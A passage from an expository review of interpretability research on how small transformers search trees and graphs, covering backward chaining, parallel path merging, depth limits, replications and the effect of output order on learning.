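The last position and the register now both hold W. In layer 5, the last position can use this shared node to find the register and copy in V, U and T together. In layer 6, it climbs one more level to S, the correct first step. A register that started from X would also help, because the two pieces only need to overlap.

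The trace follows the researchers' description of path merging, but its layer-by-layer timing is illustrative. The researchers show that the pieces exist and matter, but they don't work out the exact circuit that joins them.

Across 1,000 trees, each register tended to pick the same node number as its subgoal. The register at position 36, for example, usually picked node 6. The researchers could partly predict these choices by multiplying the vectors that represent positions by layer 1's attention weights and the vectors that represent nodes. A register switches to another node if its usual one appears only later in the prompt, where the mask hides it, or is a leaf and so has no source token. Because the training trees number their nodes at random, node 6 can be almost anywhere in the tree. In effect, the model starts climbing the tree from several arbitrary nodes, which helps only if one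 of them is useful.

To test whether registers hold these pieces of path, the researchers trained a probe on the registers' activations after layer 4 to predict which edges belong to the stored subpath. They took the labels from the model's own attention. Nearly all of a head's attention falls on one token, so they could see which nodes each register had attended to and work out what it should contain. The probe reached an F1 of 92.8 out of 100, which confirms that the information reaches the registers and remains readable there.

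To test whether the model uses these subpaths, the researchers replaced the registers' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree and measured the change in the logit difference, over ten runs of 1,000 examples. They used points where the current node has more than one child, since otherwise there is only one possible next step. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

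This is close to the pattern backward chaining predicts. The model needs only the node just below the root, so five climbs could be enough for a six-edge path, but the registers already matter at that length. Patching the registers also did not account for everything on long paths, which led the researchers to a further mechanism.

### Favouring children that are not leaves

The heads in layers 5 and 6 also perform a one-step look-ahead. They identify the children of the current node and favour those that have children themselves. Probes at the last position show this information appearing late, with F1 again out of 100:

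| Information | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the current node | 0.00 | 47.88 | 98.20 |
| Whether they are leaves | 0.00 | 49.71 | 95.76 |

Brinkmann and colleagues traced how the two heads change the scores of the output tokens. The heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. For each edge they attend to, they lower the score of its target and raise the score of its source. The heads also lower the scores of nodes already on the path.

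The ten-node tree shows why this favours children. Suppose each effect is worth one point and the current node is A. The heads skip A→B and A→C, so B and C lose nothing for being targets. B gains two points as the source of B→D and B→E, and C gains one as the source of C→F. D, F, G and I each gain a point as a source and lose one as a target, ending at zero. The leaves E, H and J each lose a point as targets, and A loses one because it is already on the path.

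As described, none of these effects depends on which leaf is the goal. If the goal were J instead of H, the correct first step would be C, but the totals would be identical and B would still be ahead because it has two children. The look-ahead can rule out dead ends, but it can't replace a search when both branches continue.

The guess works better on long paths because the trees have only 16 nodes. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of them, which leaves two for wrong turnings. If these two hang from different places on the path, both are leaves, and choosing the child that isn't a leaf is always right until the last step. At the last step, the goal is one edge away and a single climb identifies it. The guess can fail only if one spare node hangs from the other. A path of 15 edges uses every node, so it has no wrong turnings.

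"Backward chaining" describes the model's procedure well on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the model still builds each stored piece by climbing the tree, but it starts from several places and fills gaps with a one-step lookahead rule. The paper doesn't report how much of the 99.7% depends on each mechanism. A high score on the longest paths is weak evidence of how well the model searches, because those trees contain so few choices.

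### What changes with the order of the edges

The researchers trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists in leaf-first order, like the prompt above. They say preliminary observations on other orders suggest similar mechanisms, with minor variations such as different register tokens.

The hackathon project suggests the difference could be larger. In their earlier model, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that edge tokens also gather information from higher in the tree. In one example, the target token of the edge 14→10 attended to the edge 7→14, and a layer later to 8→7. By then it probably held information about nodes several levels above 10, gathered without reference to the goal. They called this edge backtracking, and their patching experiments suggested that the fifth layer passes its results to the path tokens.

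Edge backtracking requires the upper edge to come first in the prompt. In leaf-first lists, 14→10 always comes before 7→14, so the causal mask prevents backtracking. The earlier model still found the path in that order, so it did not depend on backtracking. But in a shuffled list, the upper of two consecutive edges comes first half the time, and three consecutive edges are in the right order one time in six. If the later model has the same ability, it will often have extra partial paths available that the published analysis could not detect. The leaf-first results establish that the model can chain backward from the goal, but not that this is all it does on the lists it saw in training.

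Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a model with four heads per layer on graphs in which every node can reach every other. Several paths may lead to the goal in these graphs, and the model had to output the shortest. Some heads in the first three layers behaved much as in the tree model: one copied the goal, another went back one edge, and a third went back two. In this model, however, an edge could also attend to edges that start at its target, which is closer to searching forward. The evidence is mostly attention patterns, but it suggests that backward heads can also form in models trained on graphs other than trees, and that a model can have other search heads as well.

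It is also unclear whether a second training run would produce the same circuit. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed one model in detail, and they cite research on other tasks in which small changes to the training settings or starting weights led to quite different algorithms.

### A replication with cleaner data

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, a 2026 journal paper, Davide Maltoni and Matteo Ferrara repeated the tree experiment. They started from the original code and data, kept the same network design, and changed three things.

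The first concerns the 99.7% accuracy figure. According to Maltoni and Ferrara, the original code calculates the share of correct tokens, whereas the original paper describes an exact match of the complete path. If 99.7% were the accuracy per token and errors were independent, the model would get only about 97.6% of eight-token paths completely right. The replication measures the share of complete paths that are correct.

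Maltoni and Ferrara also found a bias in how the code generates trees. The code first builds the path to the goal and then attaches the remaining nodes in increasing numerical order, whereas the original paper describes drawing trees uniformly at random and then choosing a leaf. Because of this order, a parent off the correct path always has a lower number than its child. An edge such as 12→6 can occur only if 12 is on the correct path. If 12 is one of the root's two children, a model could choose it without tracing any path to the goal. Maltoni and Ferrara removed this clue.

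Finally, they replaced each node's separate source and target tokens with a single token. The separate tokens kept a deduction head searching for an edge that ends in H from matching one that starts there. Without them, the model has to infer a node's role from its position in the pair, which it evidently can do.

After these changes, the model reached 99.9% accuracy on both the training and validation trees in about 50 passes through the training data. High accuracy on this task therefore does not require the numbering bias or the special tokens. The dispute over the original metric also matters less, since a model of the same design does well on the stricter measure.

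On the mechanism, the replication adds less. Maltoni and Ferrara say that their experiments confirmed the original findings, and they illustrate the climb with a five-layer example, but they don't report new scrubbing or patching scores for the tree task. They also note that path merging is not yet fully understood. (The caption to their illustration contains a slip. For the path 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, it has the model find the edge 4→9 and store 4, when the edge into 9 is 5→9 and the node to store is 5.)

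Their training record offers some indirect support for backward chaining. After one epoch, the model predicted nodes close to the goal much better than nodes far from it, even though the close nodes come last in the output. The model was given the correct earlier part of the path, so earlier mistakes did not affect these predictions. A model that chains backward could well learn in this order, because it reaches a node near the goal in one or two climbs, and each additional level can build on the attention heads already in place. But short distances would also be easier for other procedures, so this pattern alone doesn't show which direction the model searches.

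The model learned complete paths in a less regular order. After the first epoch, it solved only some examples with one or very few edges. By the second, paths of intermediate length were harder than both shorter and longer ones. Maltoni and Ferrara attribute this to the shape of the trees, in which the longest paths leave few nodes for side branches and so require fewer choices.

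## Merging paths from every node in parallel

The six-layer model that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed used stored path segments to help when the path was too long to trace back from the goal in the available layers. In the transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained, joining such segments seems to be the main procedure. According to their analysis, the models compute reachability for every node in the graph in parallel, including nodes irrelevant to the question.

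### Radius one, two and four

In the idealised algorithm, each node's vector stores its reachable set, and each layer performs one round of merging. The node's position attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own, so a radius of r can become 2r. On the ten-node tree with root A and goal H, the sets grow like this:

| Node | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
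| A | B, C | B, C, D, E, F | all nine other nodes |
| B | D, E | D, E, G | D, E, G, H |
| C | F | F, I | F, I, J |
| D | G | G, H | G, H |
| F | I | I, J | I, J |
| G | H | H | H |
| I | J | J | J |

E, H and J have no outgoing edges, so their sets stay empty. At radius 2, A's set contains D and D's set contains H. One more merge adds H, which is four steps from A, to A's set. The first step from A to H is B, the only child of A whose set contains H.

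Suppose that one layer brings the two ends of each edge together, which gives radius 1. Merging then needs 1 + ⌈log₂ d⌉ layers to connect nodes d steps apart, while climbing one level per layer needs 1 + d:

| Distance | Layers for climbing | Layers for merging |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 16 | 17 | 5 |
| 32 | 33 | 6 |

Neither count includes the work of picking the first step once the information is there.

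The same procedure exists in matrix form as repeated squaring. Let R₁ be a table with one row and one column per node, containing a 1 wherever the column's node is the row's node itself or one edge away from it. (This is the graph's adjacency matrix with 1s added along the diagonal.) Then

R₂ᵣ = Rᵣ · Rᵣ

where any sum above 1 counts as 1. The entry for A and H in R₄ is 1 because some node in between, here D, has a 1 in both places in R₂: D is within two steps of A, and H is within two steps of D. Each row of the table is one node's reachable set.

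An attention layer does nearly the same thing, multiplying a table of attention weights by a table of stored contents. If every position attends to exactly the nodes in its own set, both tables are Rᵣ and the layer squares it. Backward chaining from H uses only one column of the table, the nodes that can reach H, and multiplies it by R₁ at each step. This takes much less arithmetic, but each step extends the distance by only one.

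A model with one attention head per layer can't always do the full squaring. To get from radius 1 to radius 2, A has to fetch sets from both B and C, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on one position fetches only one. This problem doesn't arise on a tree if each node stores the nodes that can reach it, because every node has just one parent. The set for H is then {G} at radius 1, {G, D} at radius 2 and {G, D, B, A} at radius 4.

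### Graphs that resist shortcuts

Saparov and colleagues used directed acyclic graphs, in which no path leads back to its start but several paths may lead to the same node. The model outputs only the next node on a path to the goal.

There can be more than one such path, and so more than one right answer. During training, the researchers picked one of the paths at random as the target. During testing, they accepted any next node on any path to the goal, so a model isn't penalized for preferring a different route from the one the generator picked. This scoring doesn't depend on the reference path, but it doesn't help to judge how the model arrives at its answers.

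They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps a search from the start must cover to settle the choice:

L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| }

P is the path from the start to the goal, and the Sᵢ are the paths from the start that share no other node with P. In the ten-node tree, P and the path through C to J each have four edges, so the look-ahead is 4. If the C branch stopped at F, the look-ahead would be 2, because two steps would be enough to rule out C without finding H.

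Long look-aheads are rare in ordinary random graphs. The researchers sampled ten million graphs with 41 nodes from their "naïve" distribution, and most had a look-ahead of 1 or 2. Values above 6 are possible but, in their words, "astronomically unlikely". Training data made of such graphs therefore contains almost no examples that require searching far ahead.

The "balanced" distribution chooses the look-ahead before building each graph, so that every value is equally common. The generator first builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, then attaches one or more other chains of at least the same length to the start. At this stage, the start is always the only node without an incoming edge and every other node has exactly one, which would give the model easy clues. So the generator adds a chain leading into the start, and further nodes with randomly chosen parents and children,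 some of which have many connections. Finally, it shuffles the node numbers.

The transformer had six layers with one attention head each. Saparov and colleagues gave every token and every position its own dimensions in the vector, which makes it easier to trace what a head responds to. Without a causal mask, information about edges later in the prompt can also reach a node's position.

After 883 million training examples, a model trained on balanced graphs answered at least 96% of unseen problems correctly at every look-ahead up to 20. A model trained on naïve graphs answered 93% correctly at a look-ahead of 4 and 26% at 5. A third model was trained on star graphs, in which separate chains radiate from the start. It did well on balanced graphs but answered only 65% of problems correctly on naïve ones.

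### Rebuilding the computation from attention weights

Hou and colleagues had looked for a known tree in the attention weights. Saparov and colleagues instead reconstruct which attention operations matter for a given input, and only afterwards ask whether they form a recognisable algorithm. An attention operation here means one position copying from one other position in one layer. The method has five steps:

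1. Run the model normally and record its activations, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, change each attention weight of the final token, first to zero and then to a large value. If the logit of the model's original answer drops by more than 0.4, mark the operation as important.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers. An operation is important there if changing it noticeably alters one of the important weights in the last layer, or lowers the logit of the answer directly.
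4. For each important operation, find out what it responds to. Replace one node's number in the input with an unused number, or erase one position's label, and see whether the match between the two tokens changes.
5. Work upward from the first layer, where each vector contains only its own token and position. An operation counts as explainable if both vectors already contain what it responds to, and the receiving vector then gains the contents of the other. Discard every operation that has no chain of explainable operations connecting it to the output.

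Step 2 raises weights because the researchers found layers in which a token attends strongly to every position except one. The exception carries the information, but its weight is already low, so setting it to zero would change little.

The result is a graph of the model's computation on a single input. Producing it takes so much compute that the method is practical only for small models. A prompt of 128 tokens has about 98,000 possible attention operations over six layers, and the compute needed also multiplies with the number of input features tested.

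The researchers then classified the operations in each graph. An operation is a path merge if a head attends to its source because the two stored sets overlap, or because the source's position is one step from a node in the set. Path merging "explains" an input if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that node's token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer.

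### What counts as explained

They ran this analysis on 2,000 inputs, 100 from the naïve distribution and 100 for each look-ahead from 1 to 19. For the model trained on the full balanced distribution, path merging explained 92% to 99% of the inputs in each group. For an untrained network with random weights, it explained 5% of the naïve inputs, 5% of those with a look-ahead of 1, and none of the rest, so the method doesn't find merging in every network.

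They also counted how many merges were "maximal", meaning that they joined the largest sets available at that layer. Only maximal merges give the full doubling. Setting both shares beside the accuracy figures shows how much the word "explained" covers:

| Training graphs | Look-ahead tested | Accuracy | Inputs explained | Merges that are maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, look-ahead up to 20 | 5 | 100% | 98% | 73% |
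| Balanced, look-ahead up to 20 | 19 | 98% | 92% | 86% |
| Balanced, look-ahead up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| Balanced, look-ahead up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% | 78% |
| Naïve | 4 | 93% | 97% | 47% |
| Naïve | 5 | 26% | 88% | 23% |

The model trained on naïve graphs gets about three in four problems wrong at a look-ahead of 5, yet path merging "explains" 88% of the inputs. If the samples are representative, more than 60% of the inputs are both explained and answered wrongly. The model trained on look-aheads up to 12 falls to 50% accuracy at a look-ahead of 19, though path merging still explains 84% of the inputs. The 41 nodes leave room for little more than two long branches at that look-ahead, so 50% is roughly what guessing between them would achieve. The criterion evidently tests whether information about each node on the path reaches the final token, but not whether the model can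 use it to choose the right step.

The criterion also allows more than one kind of merging. A backward chainer that adds one edge per layer joins a growing set of nodes to a very small one, and each of those lookups would plausibly count as a path merge. It could satisfy the criterion without any doubling on paths of up to about five edges, but not on a path of 19 edges, because six layers are too few to collect the nodes one at a time. The results at long look-aheads are therefore much better evidence for parallel merging than the equally high shares at short ones.

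The analysis could also miss a second mechanism, because the sorting discards operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes connected to the start or the goal. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. An untrained network is a weak control. A trained network known to use a different correct procedure would be a stronger one, because it would show whether the criterion can distinguish merging from other correct procedures.

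The finding still holds for the model that works, because it answers correctly at distances that rule out one-step climbing and the traced merges connect the whole path. However, the share of maximal merges shows that the model only approximates the textbook algorithm. Saparov and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to learn perfect doubling, since it has more layers than necessary and the look-aheads in training aren't powers of two. They use this to explain why the model trained on look-aheads up to 12 can handle 13 and 14 but not much more, since merges large enough for the training problems can be too small for longer ones.

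### A search with no single direction

A node's vector could hold either the nodes it can reach or the nodes that can reach it. In both versions, the model merges overlapping sets, which can double in size with each layer. To see which version their models used, Saparov and colleagues took 100 graphs with a look-ahead of 9 and recorded which nodes on the correct path copied from which others.

In the model trained on look-aheads up to 20, each node mostly copied from the node one place closer to the start in layers 1 and 2, two places closer in layer 3, and four places closer in layer 4. If every copy brings the whole stored set with it, the sets extend back 1, 2, 4 and then 8 steps, as in the idealised version. This is some of the paper's best evidence for doubling, because it shows the size of the jumps, not only that a connection exists.

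The researchers conclude that this model searches backward from the goal. This reasonably describes what the sets contain, but the model does not do backward chaining in the usual sense, which starts from a known goal and visits only nodes that lead to it. Here every node on the path collects its predecessors, and the researchers hypothesize that every node off the path does too. On the ten-node tree, J would gather I, F, C and A even when the goal is H.

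The model trained on look-aheads up to 12 was harder to classify as forward or backward, because most merges in layers 1 and 4 ran backward and most in layers 2 and 3 ran forward. A model can evidently extend its sets toward the start in one layer and toward the goal in the next, and still join them wherever they overlap. Such a model has no single direction, though each layer may have one. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on the random starting weights. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the two models also had different training graphs. Testing it would require several runs on the same graphs with different starting weights.

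Either version would confuse an evaluator who expects nodes in order of height. The set for H grows from {G, D} to {G, D, B, A}, gaining B (height 1) and A (height 0) at the same time, although the reference reasoning tree derives B from A.

### Why larger graphs defeat training

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers of fixed width on graphs of several sizes, from 8 to 50 nodes, with 14 models per size and 236 million examples per model. The share of models that learned the task fell to almost nothing as the graphs grew, even though a transformer that can double its reach in every layer should be able to handle large graphs with few layers.

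Making the model bigger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but across a range of 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, size had no visible effect on how much training it took to get past the plateau and solve the task. Models with a causal mask and the position encoding common in current language models had the same trouble.

Letting the model write out its search made the problem easier, but large graphs remained difficult. In one version, the model continued a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backtracks. Three layers were enough to learn this on every graph size tested, although training became harder as the graphs grew. In another version, the model first selected a visited node with an unvisited child and then named the child. It was good at selecting the node but bad at naming the child on large graphs.

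The researchers conclude that standard training will not give future transformers a robust ability to search. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the models had at most 60 million parameters and were trained from scratch on graphs alone. The researchers acknowledge that much larger models, or a training curriculum that starts with easier problems, might do better. Several theoretical results show that the transformer architecture can represent the search procedure, so the difficulty lies in learning it.

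### How far information can spread

In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the maximum number of steps in a chain that a transformer can follow in one forward pass. Their prompts list facts such as 1→2 and 2→3 in some order, followed by a starting number. The model must output the number it reaches after a fixed number of steps. The prompt doesn't include a goal, so the model can't chain backward from one.

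They reduce the transformer to a few rules. The first layer joins the two ends of every fact. In each later layer, a position receives everything stored at any earlier position that shares a number with it. Nothing is ever lost, which amounts to assuming that the vectors are wide enough. Under these rules, the largest number of steps S that L layers can follow satisfies

2^(L−1) − 1 ≤ S ≤ (3^(L−1) − 1) / 2

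This gives 3 to 4 steps for three layers and 31 to 121 steps for six layers. The exact number depends on the order of the facts, because the causal mask lets information travel only from earlier to later positions.

The lower limit comes from joining pieces in pairs, as in the doubling above. The upper limit comes from joining three at a time: a position in the middle of the chain can take in the piece before it and the piece after it in the same layer. (A separate result on graph connectivity also arrives at a power of three.) Take the chain 1→2→3→4→5, starting at 1, in a three-layer model:

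| Layer | Position of the fact 3→4 | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

In layer 2, the position of 3→4 collects both 2→3 and 4→5, which is possible only if both come earlier in the prompt. In layer 3, the final position matches that position through the shared node 2 and receives the 5. If 4→5 comes after 3→4, no position holds the whole path from 2 to 5 before layer 3, so the final position gets no further than 4.

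Tian and colleagues hand-built a transformer that reaches the theoretical limit. They also trained an ordinary three-layer model, and its results fit the rules well. The model was 100% correct on three-step problems, 46.1% on four-step problems and 25.1% on five-step problems. On four-step problems, accuracy was about 90% when 3→4 came after both of its neighbours and about 20% otherwise. In random order, 3→4 comes after both neighbours a third of the time, so these rates predict an overall accuracy of about 43%, close to the observed 46.1%.

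This evidence is only behavioural, since the accuracy figures don't show the model's internal sets. But whether 3→4 comes after 4→5 should not affect a model that follows the chain one fact at a time. We would expect this dependence on order if the model assembles the middle of the chain before connecting it to the start.

Tian and colleagues compare their limits with an earlier construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) for a related task, in which the model repeatedly jumps back to an earlier occurrence of a token. That construction handles k jumps with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Sanford and his co-authors also show that the number of layers must grow with log k if the model is not too large and a widely used conjecture about parallel computing holds. Doubling is therefore close to the best a transformer can do on that task. The factor of three changes how many steps a given depth can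 cover, but the number of layers needed still grows logarithmically.

### Depth-first search with look-ahead

The constructions so far do all their searching before producing the first output token. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) combine merging inside the network with depth-first search in the written output.

Ma and Sojoudi begin with a model that has no look-ahead and must find an edge from the current node to one it hasn't visited. One layer of attention is poorly suited to this because an edge's source and target are separate tokens, and the target's token does not yet contain the source. They measure size as heads × width × precision, which is the number of bits a layer can deliver to one position. On dense graphs with N nodes, they prove that a single layer needs a size that grows with N², while N log N is enough with two layers.

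In their two-layer construction, the first layer copies each edge's source into the position of its target, as the trained model of Brinkmann and colleagues does. The second layer has two heads. One raises the scores of the current node's children and cancels the scores of nodes already visited. The other gives a smaller score to the node the search came from. The model therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise backtracks.

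On the ten-node tree with goal J, such a model might try B first. It would then write B, D, G, H, G, D, B, E, B, A before writing C, F, I, J, using fourteen tokens for a four-step path. The model writes out its forward search in full, and it needs no look-ahead because it is allowed to make mistakes.

Extra layers let the model avoid some of these detours. For k layers, with k at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with a look-ahead horizon of

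1 + 2^(k−3)

Before each move, this model checks whether any unvisited child can reach the goal within 2^(k−3) steps. If so, it moves to one; otherwise it follows the ordinary rule. The first layer prepares the edges, the second collects each node's immediate neighbours, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the radius, and the last selects the move. Like the model of Saparov and colleagues, this one has no causal mask.

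In the tree, C is three steps from J. With four layers, the radius is 2, the check fails, and the model may take the B branch. With five layers, the radius is 4 and the model goes directly to C. On a problem this small, the construction is no better than backward chaining, which also reaches a root four levels up with five layers. The construction uses some of its layers to prepare and to choose, so it outperforms backward chaining only at greater depth. With six layers, its horizon is 9, compared with 5 levels for backward chaining. With ten layers, its horizon is 129, compared with 9 levels.

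A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a short search. The model checks only whether a child can reach the goal within the radius, and it takes the first one that can, which may not be the closest to the goal. If the goal is out of range, the model has no more guidance than before. Ma and Sojoudi therefore separate their claim about the horizon from any claim about efficiency.

Their results on training cover much less than the construction. They proved that training the two-layer model produces correct depth-first search if the first layer and parts of the second are fixed by hand, the starting weights are carefully chosen, and the training examples are all relabelled copies of one small graph. In an experiment with 16 nodes, they tested the result on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, and the errors shrank at about the predicted rate. They did not train the deeper models, so the paper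 does not show that training would find the doubling. The evidence on whether it would comes from the trained models of Saparov and colleagues. Those models, which had no hand-built first layer, also struggled to learn depth-first search on larger graphs.

### Several paths in one vector

A model that writes out its search must choose one node at a time, because each token names one node. Chain of continuous thought removes this restriction by feeding the model's final vector back in as the next input, without first turning it into a token. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning by Superposition* how such a vector can hold many nodes at once.

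Their task is to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a given root. In their two-layer construction, the vector after c steps is

t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the root and u_v is the vector that represents node v. The vector is thus an evenly weighted sum of everything reached so far. The first layer joins the two ends of each edge. In the second, the current vector attends to every edge whose source it contains, and adds the targets. The feed-forward network then removes weak signals and evens out the weights.

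Suppose the root is B in the ten-node tree and the candidates are H and J. The sets are {B}, then {B, D, E}, then {B, D, E, G}, then {B, D, E, G, H}. At the end, the model compares the candidates with the vector and picks H.

This search follows all branches in parallel, but it starts from one node and advances one edge per step. It is standard forward chaining, one level at a time, with a whole level stored in a single vector. It doesn't merge sets from different starting points, and its reach doesn't double with each step. If the longest distance in the graph is D, D steps are enough. For written steps with a fixed number of layers, the best known result needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues have not proved that written steps can't do better, and they list this as an open problem.

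They then trained a two-layer model on problems that take three or four steps. It was almost always right when it used continuous thoughts. The same model solved about 75% of the problems with written steps or with no steps at all, and guessing would solve 50%. A twelve-layer model with written steps solved 83%.

The trained model resembles the construction, but its vector favours the most recently reached nodes, and among those the ones that lead to the answer, instead of weighting all reachable nodes equally. When the model produced its first continuous thought, edges leaving reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12, against 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path still received 2.23.

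Training may account for part of this, because its stages rewarded the model for naming the next node on the correct path after each thought. Zhu and colleagues tested this by rewarding any node at the right distance from the root instead. The model solved the task equally well and still gave extra weight to the correct path. But in both versions the rewards moved outward from the root one level at a time, so the search could be expected to do the same. The experiment shows that a model can learn to hold several paths at once, but not that it would search forward if training left the direction open. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies the training dynamics of continuous thoughts on the same task.

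Not every path-finding transformer expands a set of nodes. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a model trained to predict shortest paths that relies on distances between learned vectors for the edges. Edges that are close together in the graph get similar vectors, which the model can use to pick its next step. According to Zhu and colleagues, this model has two layers and works on small undirected graphs. It neither works backward from the goal nor merges reachable sets layer by layer, so a test designed only to distinguish those two procedures would misclassify it.

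## What decides the direction when steps are written out

The six-layer tree model has to search before it writes its first step, because that step already requires a choice. When each step follows directly from the one before, a much smaller model can chain forward.

### Two layers and a chain of implications

Maltoni and Ferrara, who repeated the tree experiment in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, found such a model on another task. Each prompt contains five rules in random order and a query:

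```
C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F, D→E | A→F
```

The model must decide whether the query follows from the rules. In training, the answer starts with the chain written in order (A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F), and underscores fill the empty places if the chain stops early. The last token is 1, for yes, only if the chain reached the query's second letter.

The model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward networks. It learned the task from 3,072 examples and made practically no mistakes on 1,024 new ones, although there are about 469 billion possible prompts. Only about 20% of training runs converged within 250 passes through the data, compared with 80% for a six-layer model with eight heads per layer.

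Suppose the model has just written "A→" and needs the next letter. As in the tree model, layer 1 has already copied the first letter of each rule to the position of its second letter. The layer 2 head matches A to the copy stored at the position of B in A→B, and outputs B. An induction head performs this step, which Maltoni and Ferrara call rule completion.

Next, the model chains rules. At the comma after A→B, layer 1 copies B forward, and the layer 2 head looks for a rule that starts with B. The model then writes B as the start of the next rule. Since the model already has B before this lookup, the lookup presumably determines whether the model continues or writes an underscore. For the final decision, the model copies F from the query to the last position and checks whether F is the second letter of any rule in the written chain.

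On 4,096 new examples, the layer 2 head put an average of 99.2% of its attention on the expected position during rule completion and 99.8% during rule chaining. Maltoni and Ferrara didn't test the circuit by swapping activations, so this evidence is observational. But the model has two heads and no feed-forward networks, so few other components could perform these steps.

This is standard forward chaining, and the model doesn't use the goal until the end. In one training run, the model could write every chain correctly by epoch 50, but its yes-or-no answers were still right only 54.7% of the time. It learned to check for the goal in later epochs.

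No letter in the generated data starts more than one rule, so the chains never fork and the model can ignore the goal. No letter ends more than one rule either, so a model could presumably learn to write the chain from F back to A just as easily. The model chains forward because the training answers list the steps in that order.

### The fork at the root

Maltoni and Ferrara then trained the same two-layer model on the 16-node trees. It got 54% of unseen trees right after 50 epochs when it had to write the path from root to leaf, and 99.7% after two epochs when it had to write the path from leaf to root.

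In the ten-node tree with root A and goal H, for example, the model has to climb from H to B in a single forward pass to choose between A→B and A→C. With two layers, it can climb at most one level, to G. Climbing to G is enough to choose the next step only once the written path has reached D.

In the other direction there are no forks, so the model needs only one lookup per token.

The model scores 54% even though it can't look ahead to the goal from most forks. Maltoni and Ferrara don't break this figure down, but it may be this high because long paths in a 16-node tree leave few nodes for wrong turns, and two layers are enough to work out the last steps. The comparison is still good evidence that output order matters, because the network and trees are the same in both cases and both answers list the same nodes.

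### Counting letters instead of following rules

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained models to answer the implication problems with a single 0 or 1, without writing the chain. Even their six-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained on 150,000 examples, memorised the training set and did no better than chance on new problems. Six layers are enough in principle to follow a chain of five rules, but the model didn't learn to do this.

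The result was different with an earlier version of the data, in which every positive example was a complete chain of five rules and every negative example had one extra letter that broke the chain. For example, the rules A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E and E→F contain six distinct letters. Replacing D→E with D→K breaks the chain and raises the number to seven. A two-layer model learned to answer correctly without written steps, but it had no induction heads, and further tests showed that it counted the distinct letters in the prompt.

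When it wrote out its steps, a model trained on the same biased data behaved much like the forward chainer described above. It could still have gotten the last token by counting letters, but counting couldn't have produced the chain.

The tree task had a similar problem. In this version, the researchers removed one edge from each tree and asked whether the root could still reach the leaf. Without written steps, the six-layer model scored 80% to 90% when the node numbers contained the bias that the replication later removed, and 50% to 60% without that bias.

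### A proof for a single layer

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* shows how a model can use a written backward path to choose the right branch at each fork. The model needs only one layer, partly because each input position already contains both ends of an edge.

To write the path from goal to root, the model needs one attention head. If a_i is the vector for the current node i, and a_j is the vector for the node at the end of some edge, the head gives that edge the score

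a_jᵀ B a_i

where B is a matrix that the model learns. The researchers construct a B for which the score is α when i and j are the same node and 0 otherwise. As α grows, nearly all the attention goes to the edge that ends in the current node, and the head copies that edge.

To produce the path from root to goal, the model needs two heads and writes the path twice. On the ten-node tree, it writes:

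```
H–G, G–D, D–B, B–A, then A–B, B–D, D–G, G–H
```

One head finds the next pair, and the other tracks the stage and switches it when the climb reaches the root. After the switch, the first head reads from the pairs the model has written instead of the original list of edges. Those pairs don't include A→C, so there is only one way to go from A.

The researchers prove that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, finds these solutions when the weights start at zero. The number of updates needed to reach a training loss of ε grows roughly as 1/ε for the backward path and 1/ε^1.5 for the two-stage version. They also prove that the trained model works on trees of other shapes and depths.

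These proofs make the strong assumptions that the node vectors are perpendicular to each other, the training trees are perfect binary trees, and many of the weights are fixed in advance. In small experiments with sampled trees, the loss also approached zero on 1,024 test trees whose nodes had up to three children. The training answers for the two-stage version contain the backward path and a marker for each stage, so the theorem doesn't cover training on the root-to-goal path alone.

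### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, studied what happens in that case. Their path-star graph has several arms of equal length that leave a central start node, and the goal is the end of one arm. Removing E from the ten-node tree produces a path-star graph with two arms:

```
A --> B --> D --> G --> H   (goal)
|
+---> C --> F --> I --> J
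```

The model must write A, B, D, G, H. Only the choice between B and C is difficult, because the arm has no forks after that.

Language models usually learn through teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct tokens before it. To predict D, the model only needs to find the edge B→D, because B is already in its input. It can predict G and H in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

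Once the model has learned this lookup, it can learn to search only from the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this makes learning much harder, because the model must get every lookup from H to B right before its predictions improve at all. With ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one of 10,000 combinations would work, and a combination with three correct lookups would do no better than a random one. They prove that learning takes exponential time under assumptions of this kind.

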